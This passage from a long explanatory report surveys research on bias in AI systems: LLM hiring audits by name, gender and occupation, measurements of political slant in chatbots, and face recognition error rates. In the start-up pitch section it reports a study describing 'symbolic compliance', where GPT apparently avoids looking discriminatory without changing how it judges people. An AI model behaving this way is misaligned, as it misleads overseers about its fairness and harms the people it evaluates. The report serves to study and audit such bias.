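(The paper dates Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, a year before Anthropic released it, but the correction doesn't change the pattern.)

No model released after 2023 significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured black names, though the results for Gemini and Grok are no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Ten of the twelve later models in the gender test favoured women, and Gemma's small gap is no longer significant after the same correction.

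Gao and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5-turbo's racial gap, at 2.12 points, is larger than the 1.6 points found among human employers. The two gaps are hard to compare because the model advanced 91% of candidates. It advanced roughly 92% of white-named candidates and 90% of black-named ones, so white names got about 2% more callbacks, compared with 50% more in 2004. The relative difference is larger for rejections, since the model rejected black-named candidates about a quarter more often.

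American regulators usually look at the ratio between two groups' selection rates. Under the "four-fifths rule", they treat a rate below 80% of another group's as initial evidence of discrimination. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) recommends applying this test to hiring models before anyone uses them. GPT-3.5-turbo passes easily, with a ratio of about 98%, but Claude 3 Haiku probably fails. It advanced about a quarter of candidates, so a gap of 5.8 points means it advanced roughly 22% of men and 28% of women, a ratio of 79%. No other result in the table is close to the 80% limit.

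A model with a gap near zero may still respond to names. GPT-oss-120b gave the two candidates different answers in 2,803 pairs, or 12% of the total, which is twice the share for GPT-3.5-turbo. Of these, 1,382 favoured the white name and 1,421 the black one, so neither group lost overall, but a different name might have changed the result for many individual applicants. Some of the differences could be random variation in the service that ran the model, which the researchers could have measured by sending the same application twice. The model's results also need some caution because it advanced 13% of candidates in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although the prompt and the advertisements were the same, and the paper doesn't explain why.

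Gao and colleagues also switched off step-by-step reasoning where they could and allowed only one-word answers. The advertisement gave only the company, job title, place and date, with no description of the work. An employer's system would normally have more information, and the study doesn't show whether the gaps would then grow or shrink.

However, fuller applications have produced bias in the same direction. *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, an undated Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative summary of research by Prasanna Tambe and others, describes a test in which 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral assessed CVs together with interview transcripts. When the researchers changed only names and pronouns, women and racial minorities scored slightly higher than white men, often by a few percentage points. The result held when they reworded the prompt, removed the transcripts,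 or changed the district described from diverse to mostly white.

### What changed after 2023

Gao and colleagues suggest that early models reproduced a preference for white names in their pre-training data, that post-training then overcorrected, and that developers have since moved towards neutrality. OpenAI's models fit this account, going from +2.12 to −0.61 and then −0.14. But GLM-5.1, the newest model in the table, has the second-largest gap in favour of black names, so the move towards neutrality doesn't hold across developers.

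The first part depends on a single model, GPT-3.5-turbo, which had also been through post-training, so its preference for white names may not have come from public data. Other early evidence is mixed. Veldanda and colleagues tested a few models in 2023 and detected no bias by race or gender, though Gao and colleagues object that the CVs in that study differed in more than the names. The University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024) reported racial and gender bias in how three models ranked CVs. According to Kitahara and Yamaguchi, those models preferred white names in 85% of comparisons and disadvantaged black men most. The models compared vectors for the CV and the job, much as Caliskan and colleagues did with single words, and did not answer as assistants. That may be why they stayed closer to the associations in web text.

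A better way to find the cause is to compare base models with the assistants that developers made from them. Wang, Shen and Thaler did this across 177 occupations in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*. The models favored women and black candidates over otherwise comparable men and white candidates, and penalized disabled candidates. Base models showed only small differences, which post-training enlarged, including the penalty for disabled candidates. The increase in that penalty is hard to explain if developers were simply overcorrecting for past discrimination.

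Tests of saved checkpoints showed that stereotype associations appear early in pre-training, but most of this unequal treatment in hiring seems to arise later. In most of these hiring tests, current assistants also favored minority candidates, so the results don't support the claim that training on public data biases them against minorities.

However, the averages may hide a group that is still at a disadvantage. In 2025, An and colleagues published an experiment in which models including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored more than 360,000 CVs with randomly assigned identities. According to the summary in *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026), female names scored higher than male names at comparable qualifications, but the names of black men scored lower. Gao and colleagues could have missed such a pattern because they report race and gender separately. Suppose a model advances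 black women 4 percentage points more often than white women, and black men 2 points less often than white men. With equal numbers of men and women, the audit would report a 1-point gap in favour of black candidates.

### The same applicant in different occupations

*Automating inequality?* appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences on 16 November 2026, and Bocconi University in Milan publicised it two days later. Its main result was more complicated than the headlines that month, in which the press reported that AI disadvantages women looking for work.

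*Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (Antipov, 2026), the fullest press account, lists six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models wrote 35,280 CVs for 98 American occupations, an average of 60 per model and occupation, with the applicant's sex varied and other conditions held constant. They then scored the candidates and suggested salaries. Women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where women hold fewer than 10% of the jobs, and had an advantage of about the same size where they hold more than 80%. The average gap across all the occupations was close to zero.

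Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School thinks this explains why earlier studies contradicted one another (SMC España, *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades*, 2026). The two effects cancel out, so a system can look fair on average without being fair in any particular occupation. He recommends auditing each occupation separately.

Small differences in scores can matter more when an employer sets a cut-off. If the pass mark is 80, a 2.7% reduction takes a candidate from 81 to 78.8, which is a fail. In the study's hiring simulation, women applying for the most male-dominated jobs were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass the first screen.

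Part of the difference came from the CVs themselves. Models more often described women as friendly and willing to take on extra duties. An earlier study had found that models made women younger and less experienced. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references, a separate program could still identify the intended sex from the wording 81% of the time. In a true matched-pair test, the researchers changed only the stated sex on a CV, and the scores still changed. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) reports that more detail about education and experience reduced some of the differences in the generated CVs but did not remove every difference in how the models assessed them.

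Earlier audits found the same dependence on occupation:

- *JobFair* (2024) had ten models score CVs with the sex changed. Seven were biased against men in at least one industry, and the bias was strongest in healthcare.
- Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) gave mid-sized open-source models 332,044 real job advertisements and asked whether an equally qualified man or woman should get an interview. Most models favoured men, especially for well-paid jobs, but women did better in occupations associated with them.
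- Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) used more than 14,000 invented Mexican CVs. Female truck drivers scored higher when relabelled as men, and male nurses and primary school teachers gained when relabelled as women.

Cancellation can't explain every disagreement. Gao and colleagues found an average preference for women, the November study found almost none, and Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi found a preference for men. The studies covered different mixes of occupations and gave the models different amounts of information. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi told their models only that the two candidates were equally qualified, which left the models little to use except stereotypes.

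An assistant could recommend women for interview slightly more often and still advise them to ask for less money. When the researchers in the November study stated the applicant's sex, the models suggested 1.6% less for women on average, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. The difference reached about $186 in occupations where the real pay gap is especially wide. When the researchers used names instead, five of the six models still suggested less for women in those occupations, while GPT-5.4 tended to suggest more. Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026) describes a Harvard and MIT study of 86,000 AI responses that also found very different salary advice for the same candidate depending on gender.

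### The wording of the advertisement

Most audits vary only the candidate, but Kitahara and Yamaguchi, of the Japanese recruitment company Recruit, also varied the job advertisement. They stated each candidate's sex or race outright and asked six small open-weight models (3 to 8 billion parameters) to rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly they would recommend a job to the candidate.

When advertisements used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", women averaged 6.72 and men 6.85. When they used words such as "collaborative" and "supportive", women averaged 7.53 and men 7.11. The same models slightly favoured men for one set of jobs and women for the other. The two sets also had different job titles, such as "Regional Director" and "Patient Care Coordinator", but most of the effect remained when the researchers hid the titles. The drop in women's scores from the "collaborative" set to the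 "competitive" set was statistically significant and the smaller drop in men's was not, but that alone doesn't prove that the drops differ.

To test for racial bias, the researchers wrote two advertisements for each job title. The inclusive version welcomed applicants from underrepresented backgrounds. The other used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit", which can signal that an employer prefers people like its current staff.

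| Candidate | Inclusive wording | "Cultural fit" wording | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | −2.20 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | −1.97 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 | −1.57 |
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | −1.00 |

White candidates have the lowest average under both wordings, as the middle columns show, which complicates Kitahara and Yamaguchi's description of the larger falls as a penalty for candidates who are not white. The "cultural fit" wording mostly removed a large advantage that the other groups had under the inclusive wording. The task may account for some of this advantage. The models were judging whether a job suited a person, rather than ranking applicants for a vacancy as an employer would, and an advertisement that invites underrepresented applicants arguably does suit them better.

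These gaps are much larger than any in Gao and colleagues' table, probably in part because the labels are explicit. A name is only indirect evidence of race, whereas a line reading "Black or African American" signals to the model that race is part of the task. Small models may also handle such a line less carefully than large ones.

### Side by side, and in what order

Models showed more bias in the earlier tests of names and dialects when they compared people side by side, and the same happens with CVs. In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, Rozado (2025) gave 22 models a job description and asked them to choose between two CVs, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, then repeated the test with the names swapped. The models favoured the women's names across a range of professions. When they assessed the same CVs one at a time, their ratings were much closer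 to equal.

The swap matters because the two CVs were not identical. A model that always chose the better CV, or always chose whichever CV came first, would choose the woman once and the man once in each pair of trials, or 50% each.

*Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), written for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, extended this design to 20 models and 24 kinds of decision. In the twelve where being chosen was good for the person, such as a promotion or a mortgage, the models chose the woman 56.4% of the time. Cases in which a model chose the woman both times therefore outnumbered those in which it chose the man both times by about 13 in every 100 pairs. Removing the line that stated each person's gender lowered the women's share only to 54.1%, since the names still indicated gender. The preference was statistically significant in every scenario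 except the two about medical treatment.

Ethnicity made much less difference. Across all the models, white candidates were chosen slightly less often when a line stated their ethnicity, and the difference disappeared when that line was removed and only names remained. Rozado made the models choose between two different documents, so a real difference in quality could easily outweigh a weak racial preference. Gao and colleagues used identical pairs, which are better at detecting small effects.

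A candidate's position in the prompt mattered slightly more than their sex. In the gender test, models chose the first-listed person 57.2% of the time in the favourable decisions. Roy and colleagues found the opposite preference in four open-weight models from 2025 and 2026, which picked the stronger of two CVs more often when it came second. With four CVs, the models were most likely to pick the best one when it came last. Two of them, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, chose the stronger of two CVs less than half the time when it came first, so position could outweigh a real difference in qualifications.

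The studies used different models and documents, and neither explains why the direction of the order effect differs. An employer can balance the effect without knowing its direction by running each comparison in both orders and averaging the results. Rozado recommends something similar. With many candidates, an employer can avoid the effect by scoring each one separately.

Roy and colleagues also tested names, using 210 CVs for 14 kinds of job in India. They compared surnames associated with Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which the Indian constitution protects, with other surnames, and found no statistically significant effect on scores or shortlisting. Some individual gaps were still large. One model scored the same weakened CV 55 under "Pooja Nadar", which has a protected-group surname, and 78 under "Pooja Duraisamy", while another model gave a similar gap in the opposite direction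 for a different job. Anyone searching thousands of scores will find pairs like these, even if names have no systematic effect. The examples show that the scores are unstable, which is a reason not to reject someone on a single run.

### Blame, layoffs and start-ups

In Rozado's other twelve decisions, the chosen person faced a bad outcome, such as being laid off, evicted or deported. The models chose men 51.3% of the time, close to an even split, whereas a general preference for women should have protected women from these outcomes. The only scenario with a significant difference by itself was a couple's quarrel, in which the models more often blamed the man. The preference for women in promotions and admissions therefore seems to depend on whether being chosen is a benefit.

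Tristan Botelho and Qingyang Wang of the Yale School of Management studied investment instead. In their *Bias In, Symbolic Compliance Out?* (2026), GPT judged start-up pitches that differed only in the founder's name, in a project with 26,000 evaluations. One experiment used 2,000 proposals with names suggesting white or black men and women, according to a Taiwanese news report, 何 (2026), *AI評估表面公正實則不公平 研究揭露大型語言模型潛藏偏見*. GPT scored the proposals from white women, black men and black women slightly higher than those from white men and ranked them last less often, but they were no more likely to win.

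These results are compatible if GPT mainly moved weak proposals up from the bottom. Moving a pitch from fifth place to fourth raises its score and spares it last place, but doesn't affect who gets the money. Botelho and Wang call this "symbolic compliance", meaning that the model avoids looking discriminatory without changing how it evaluates people. That interpretation is open to question because the names were assigned at random, so a fair judge would also produce an equal chance of winning. The unequal treatment was at the bottom of the ranking, where white men came last more often than they should have.

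The researchers' other experiment supports their interpretation better. They showed GPT a low score from a simulated human colleague, along with the colleague's reasons. When the reasons openly relied on the founder's identity, GPT raised the score noticeably. When the same bias was presented as a business criticism, it raised the score much less. A prejudiced investor who talks about "market risk" could therefore influence the model more easily than one who mentions race. But the model had no certain way to detect insincere criticism, and a careful human colleague might have given it some weight too.

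### From the test to the hiring decision

A matched-pair audit can establish that a model treats identical cases unequally in the task the researchers set, but not who gets a job. None of these experiments followed real applicants, and employers may use different prompts, hide names or have a person review the results. Human review doesn't reliably prevent bias, though. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite an experiment by Wilson and colleagues (2025) in which 528 people screened CVs with simulated AI recommendations that favoured some races, and followed moderately biased recommendations up to 90% of the time.

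The method also misses any disadvantage that comes from the content of the application. Suppose a screening model marks down every candidate with a two-year gap in employment. It would score identical CVs the same whatever the name, so it would pass the audit. But if more women than men in the applicant pool had taken time off to raise children, it would still reject more of the women. To detect this, an auditor needs records of the real applicants and their results, the kind of records at issue in the lawsuit over Workday's screening software.

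## Opinion tests and user ratings: political, national and cultural slant

Questions about tax or immigration lack the clear standard of a hiring audit, where two identical applications deserve the same score. Researchers disagree about how to tell whether a model's answers to such questions lean to one side. Some give the model a political questionnaire and make it pick from fixed answers. Others compare its answers with opinion surveys of real populations, or ask people from different parties to rate what it writes. These methods can give different results for the same company's models.

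### What a forced choice adds

The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire with 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Each has four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The answers place people on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found 12 earlier papers that had given the test to language models. In ten of them, the prompt pushed the model to pick one of the four answers.

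Most of the "opinions" that the test recorded for GPT-3.5 appeared only under that pressure. When the researchers gave it the statements and options without insisting on a choice, it picked an option for one statement out of 62. When they added that it had to pick one "or I will lose my job", it picked an option for 61. They also read 100 answers from ten models in which the model had not picked an option. Of these, 95 included an emphatic statement that the model could not express an opinion, and 63 included arguments for both sides.

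The forced answers also depended on small changes in wording. GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view". Across ten phrasings of the same request, its overall position shifted by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same chart.

Finally, the researchers had GPT-3.5 take a clear stance in free text, such as a blog post. It mostly disagreed with 19 statements that it had mostly agreed with in the multiple-choice version, and no statement moved the other way. Röttger and colleagues describe the new answers as more right-leaning and libertarian. But since every change was from agreement to disagreement, the format may simply affect how readily the model agrees. In that case, the apparent shift in ideology depends on how the test's statements happen to be worded.

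*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) still defends the test as a consistent basis for comparing many models, and cites Rozado's finding that models lean the same way on different questionnaires. Röttger and colleagues' results support this narrower claim, since the two models they tested with rephrased questions stayed on the libertarian left throughout. A forced choice can probably show which way a model leans, but it is a poor guide to how far it leans or what it tells a user.

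A model's answers to opinion questions may not predict how it handles political material. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that closed commercial models gave markedly more progressive answers on cultural questions than open-weight ones. Yet when the models sorted news articles by political leaning, they often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. A model that judged articles relative to its own progressive answers would be expected to label neutral ones as right-leaning instead. The models were generally bad at this task, recognising 19.2% of far-left content and only 2.0% of far-right content.

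### Comparing answers with real populations

Researchers can also ask a model the same questions that pollsters have asked the public. Suppose 60% of people in one country agree with a statement and 30% in another do, and the model gives "agree" a probability of 55%. The model is then 5 percentage points from the first country and 25 from the second. Durmus and colleagues made this kind of comparison in 2023 with questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. This is evidence of a cultural slant, but the model is several generations old and the questions were still multiple choice.

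A Swedish team studied models' writing instead of fixed answers. According to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), the researchers gave six models 107 issues from Swedish politics, such as whether to nationalise schools, and 77 kinds of writing task, including opinion pieces and social media posts. They classified just over 148,000 texts as positive, negative or neutral towards each proposal, then compared them with the political parties' positions in the 2026 election campaign.

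No party clearly benefited, and most models usually ended up near the middle. GPT mostly wrote neutral and balanced texts. Grok was the exception, deviating significantly on migration, crime and gender. A model near the middle overall could still have opposite slants on individual issues that cancel out, as the hiring gaps between women and men did across occupations.

### What American users see

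Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, political scientists at Dartmouth and Stanford, let users decide what counts as slanted. They showed 10,007 Americans pairs of anonymised answers from 24 models on 30 political topics (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). Participants made 180,126 assessments, about 18 each.

Both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as leaning towards Democratic views. On 18 of the 30 questions, people thought almost every model's answer leaned left, according to Stanford's business school. One widely used model was seen as leaning left on 24 topics. These counts show how widespread the perceived slant was, but not how strong. Participants rated OpenAI's models as the most slanted and Google's Gemini models as the most neutral.

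The abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025) notes that most of the topics involve trade-offs between values. Facts alone cannot settle those trade-offs, so it is less likely that such ratings simply reflect people mistaking accurate information for bias. Many Democrats also perceived a left-wing slant, which supports the same conclusion because they had less reason to object to it. Westwood and his co-authors caution that perceived slant is only one of several things a company or government might want to measure.

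The researchers then told the models to be neutral. The answers expressed more ambivalence, and people, especially Republicans, saw less slant in them. Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models. Much of the slant users had noticed was therefore a default that a short instruction could change.

The ranking of OpenAI and Google had not changed a year later. Schaul's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026), a Washington Post test modelled on the same research, found that the model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments in nearly every answer and only right-leaning arguments in one. Gemini presented both sides in more than 90% of its answers. Even Grok, which its makers market as an alternative to liberal chatbots, used left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones on average.

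### How OpenAI and Anthropic define neutrality

OpenAI's own results look very different. Its *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, with five versions of a question on each of 100 topics. One neutral version is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative version begins "Our country is being invaded". OpenAI holds that a neutral model may match the user's tone but should not change its reasoning, coverage or facts with the slant of the question.

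Another model reads each answer and looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when several are legitimate
- refusing to answer without a good reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and GPT-5's scores were about 30% lower. Strongly worded liberal questions led to less balanced answers than strongly worded conservative ones. GPT-5 thinking, one of the models tested, graded the answers, including its own.

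OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The rate among political responses could be much higher, because most people use ChatGPT for things other than politics. If one response in 1,000 were about politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 10% of the political ones. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, objects that the company never defines "bias", and that the five faults it lists mostly concern how the chatbot behaves, such as whether it acts as if it had opinions.

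*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) tests a model's neutrality with 1,350 pairs of prompts that take opposite sides, such as a request for an essay defending the Democrats' health policy and a request for one defending the Republicans'. The model counts as even-handed if it helps with both in similar depth and with evidence of similar strength. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score.

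| Model (November 2025) | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The test conditions differed because Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their makers' standing instructions, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. Claude's instructions include a request to be even-handed.

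Anthropic's later models score higher. In September 2026 the company reported 98.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1 without those instructions, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The gain came from requests for humorous political stories and for attempts to persuade the user, and refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. On 14 October 2026 it announced 99% for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The Stochastic Parrot, an automated news site, reported in *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) that it could find no number of pairs, grader or margin of error for that figure. The site ran 36 pairs of its own through Sonnet and Haiku, and a judge model from another company rated 34 to 36 of them even-handed. The result is good, but 36 pairs are too few to check a figure as precise as 99%.

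A Claude model also graded the answers in Anthropic's tests. In the 2025 test, GPT-5 agreed with its verdicts 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. Claude and GPT-5 differed most over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. What counts as neutral therefore depends partly on the grader.

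A model could score well on these pairs and still show a visible slant elsewhere. For example, it could write equally good essays for both parties on request, yet offer only left-leaning arguments when someone asks an open question about gun control. Anthropic's test mostly measures how evenly a model handles paired requests, while Westwood's participants and the Washington Post measured something closer to slant in answers to open questions.

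### The same text from a Chinese author

Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale of the University of Zurich applied the matched-pair audit to political opinions, changing only the supposed author of a text. According to *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, the university's account of their November 2025 paper, four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) each wrote 50 statements on each of 24 controversial topics, including vaccine mandates and climate policy. All four models then judged every statement, sometimes with no author given and sometimes with a label naming another model or a person of a certain nationality, for a total of 192,000 assessments.

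Without a label, the models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. Spitale concludes that there is "no LLM war of ideologies". The result suggests that these models didn't simply take the side of their makers' countries, but it can't show that they were neutral, because four models with the same slant would also agree. The American ratings suggest that most models lean the same way.

When a text was labelled with a source, the models agreed with it less, and sometimes not at all. Agreement fell most when the researchers attributed the text to "a person from China", and this drop occurred in all four models, including the Chinese one. On geopolitical subjects such as Taiwan's sovereignty, DeepSeek's agreement with a text fell by as much as 75%. Most models also agreed slightly less with a text when told that another AI had written it.

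This is unequal treatment of identical cases, and it complicates the earlier finding that post-training had moved Qwen towards favouring China. A model could apparently favour a country and still judge text less favourably when it is attributed to one of that country's citizens. Germani suggests that DeepSeek associated Chinese authors with a different view of Taiwan, in which case it was judging the text partly by what such authors usually believe. A user can check for this by running the same evaluation with and without the author's details, though leaving them out is safer when they don't matter to the task.

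### Why there is no agreed zero point

Neutrality between parties, agreement with public opinion and accuracy are different standards, and a model that meets one can look biased by the other two. Suppose 70% of a country's voters support a new tax, one of its two main parties opposes it, and good evidence shows that it would raise half as much money as its supporters expect. A model that is neutral between the parties gives each side equal space. A model that matches public opinion favours the tax in 70% of its answers. An accurate model has to correct the supporters' estimate, which helps the party that opposes the tax.

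The political centre also differs between countries. Americans rated OpenAI's models as the most slanted in 2025, while the Swedish researchers singled out GPT for its neutral texts in 2026. The model versions and tasks were different, which may explain most of this. But a text favouring publicly funded health care could be near the centre of Swedish politics and well to the left in the United States.

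Comparisons of political leaders raise the same difficulty. Euronews reported in July 2026 on a study that found chatbots were more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones (*AI more critical of Western leaders than autocrats, study finds*). Criticising all leaders equally would be neutral in one sense, but it would be inaccurate if some had done much worse things than others. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias or way to measure it.

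### The American rule on "unbiased AI"

The United States government has nevertheless written a definition into its purchasing rules. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which covers language models that federal agencies buy. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), an 11 December memorandum from OMB, the White House budget office, explains how agencies should apply the order's two principles. "Truth-seeking" means the model answers factual questions truthfully, puts historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means the model is a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". As Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*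 (2025) notes, the order gives "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an example of an ideological bias or social agenda.

Agencies had to update their internal policies by 11 March 2026 and add the principles to new contracts and, where possible, to existing ones. Companies whose models break the rules could lose their contracts. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) told its own buyers about the requirement in a procurement letter.

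Russell Vought, the head of the budget office, defends the policy as a way to increase trust in AI. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reports that the policy requires vendors to measure political bias and disclose the results. Some Democrats fear that the order will push chatbots to the right. Hall, one of the researchers behind the user ratings, objected in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration had not yet explained how to define or measure ideological bias, or how to avoid sliding into censorship. The choice of measure matters because a vendor that can choose its own test could report near-perfect even-handedness for a model that most users consider slanted.

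The source of a slant also matters under the rule. According to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*, the neutrality principle forbids developers from intentionally encoding political judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. An unintended slant learned from web text would therefore seem to satisfy this principle, although it could still violate the one about truth. Deliberately training the model to counteract that slant might be harder to justify under the neutrality principle.

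## Error rates and generated images: bias in vision models

People disagree about what is politically neutral, but whether two photographs show the same person has a correct answer, so bias in face recognition means unequal error rates. An image generator asked for "a doctor" has no single correct person to show, so researchers compare its output with an outside reference, usually labour statistics. Both kinds of system learn largely from photographs on the web, but they go wrong for different reasons.

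### How one threshold produces unequal errors

A face recognition system converts each photograph into a template, a list of numbers much like the vector for a word, and calculates a similarity score for two templates. If the score reaches a threshold the system's owner has chosen, the system reports a match. A false match occurs when photographs of two different people reach the threshold, and a false non-match occurs when two photographs of one person fall short of it. Raising the threshold makes false matches rarer and false non-matches more common.

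Trouble starts when strangers in one group look more alike to the system than strangers in another. Suppose the scores for pairs of strangers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and average 40 in group A and 47 in group B. (The numbers are invented.)

| Threshold | False matches per 100,000 pairs, group A | False matches per 100,000 pairs, group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3.2 | 48 | 15 |
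| 87 | 0.13 | 3.2 | 24 |

A seven-point difference in average score produces a fifteenfold difference in errors because the threshold is in the tail of the score distribution, where a small shift in scores greatly changes the error rate. Raising the threshold to 87 removes more than 90% of the false matches in both groups but increases the ratio between their error rates, so the ratio means little without the error rates themselves.

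Giving group B its own threshold of 87 would equalise the rates. But *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that a system usually can't change its threshold according to who is in the photograph. NIST runs the main public tests of these systems.

### From Gender Shades to the newest NIST tables

Public concern dates largely from *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that classify people's sex from photographs. The test used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. These are error rates for classifying sex, although people often cite them as error rates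 for face recognition, which identifies individuals. Microsoft soon greatly reduced its errors on black women by balancing its training data, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

*NIST Releases First of-its-Kind Report Detailing Demographic Differences in Face Recognition Algorithms* describes the agency's 2019 study of nearly 200 face recognition algorithms, which used more than 18 million photographs of over 8 million people. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates often differed by a factor of less than three. Some algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, the reverse of the usual pattern.

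In NIST's tables of March 2025, the gap between West Africans and Eastern Europeans was still within that range. The Federation of American Scientists averaged results for the ten most accurate systems and found about 23 times as many false matches for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times as many for women as for men, and 2.9 times as many for people over 65 as for people aged 20 to 35. These differences compound, and the most accurate system wrongly matched about one pair in 50 among West African women over 65, compared with one in 15,000 among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. The exact ratio between those two rates, 358, is less reliable than the averages because small groups give noisy estimates.

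Accuracy has improved much more than equality between groups. The best system in January 2025 missed 0.13% of true matches, about a third of the rate in 2020. NIST sets every system's threshold to produce the same overall rate of false matches, 3 in 100,000, so improvements appear in its tables as fewer missed matches. A system's owner can instead raise the threshold to reduce false matches. The number of people harmed can then fall while the ratio between groups stays the same.

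The ratio can also fall. Eight companies had submitted at least four versions to NIST. Of these, Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing reduced their gaps by region, sex and age, while SenseTime's grew. It is hard to call the gap inherent when some developers narrow it and others widen it, but it hasn't disappeared. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk by the NIST scientist who presents these tests, reported that one algorithm wrongly matched one in 24,000 pairs of men aged 20 to 35 from Eastern Europe and one in 1,550 from West Africa.

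Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a leading face recognition company, told the Federation that the racial gap in practice is closer to a factor of 1.5. He has an interest in a low figure, but NIST's figures may well be too high. Photographs from different countries come from different cameras, and a visa photograph filed under the wrong name looks like a false match. If these errors are more common in some countries, they inflate those countries' false match rates.

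When a system searches a database, each additional person in it adds another chance of a false match. NIST's examples from its search tests, updated in December 2025, include a false positive rate about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and one about 19 times as high for West African women. The database held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women, so group size alone might explain a factor of about three. Group size can't explain the higher rate for West African women, because the database held only 10,675 of them. Adjusted for group size, their gap per comparison would be nearer 50 than 19, assuming that most false matches fall within the same group. In another example, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

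### The British police search

British police use an older algorithm, Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan 5.5, to compare photographs of unknown suspects with custody photographs in the Police National Database, an intelligence system that forces share. On 4 December 2025 the Home Office published the National Physical Laboratory's test of the algorithm, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), with a *Summary* (2025). The test used 401 people, mostly hired extras plus some police cadets, and a reference set of about 180,000 custody photographs, split equally between men and women of three ethnic groups.

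In 3,914 searches, the person was not in the reference set, so any result above the threshold was a false positive. The table gives the share of these searches that produced a false positive and the share of true matches the algorithm found when the person was in the set.

| Threshold | White | Asian | Black | Black men | Black women | True matches found, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 26.8% | 71.6% | 99.8% |
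| 0.75 | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 6.2% | 38.5% | 99.5% |
| 0.80 | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.4% | 9.9% | 99.0% |
| 0.85 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 97.4% |
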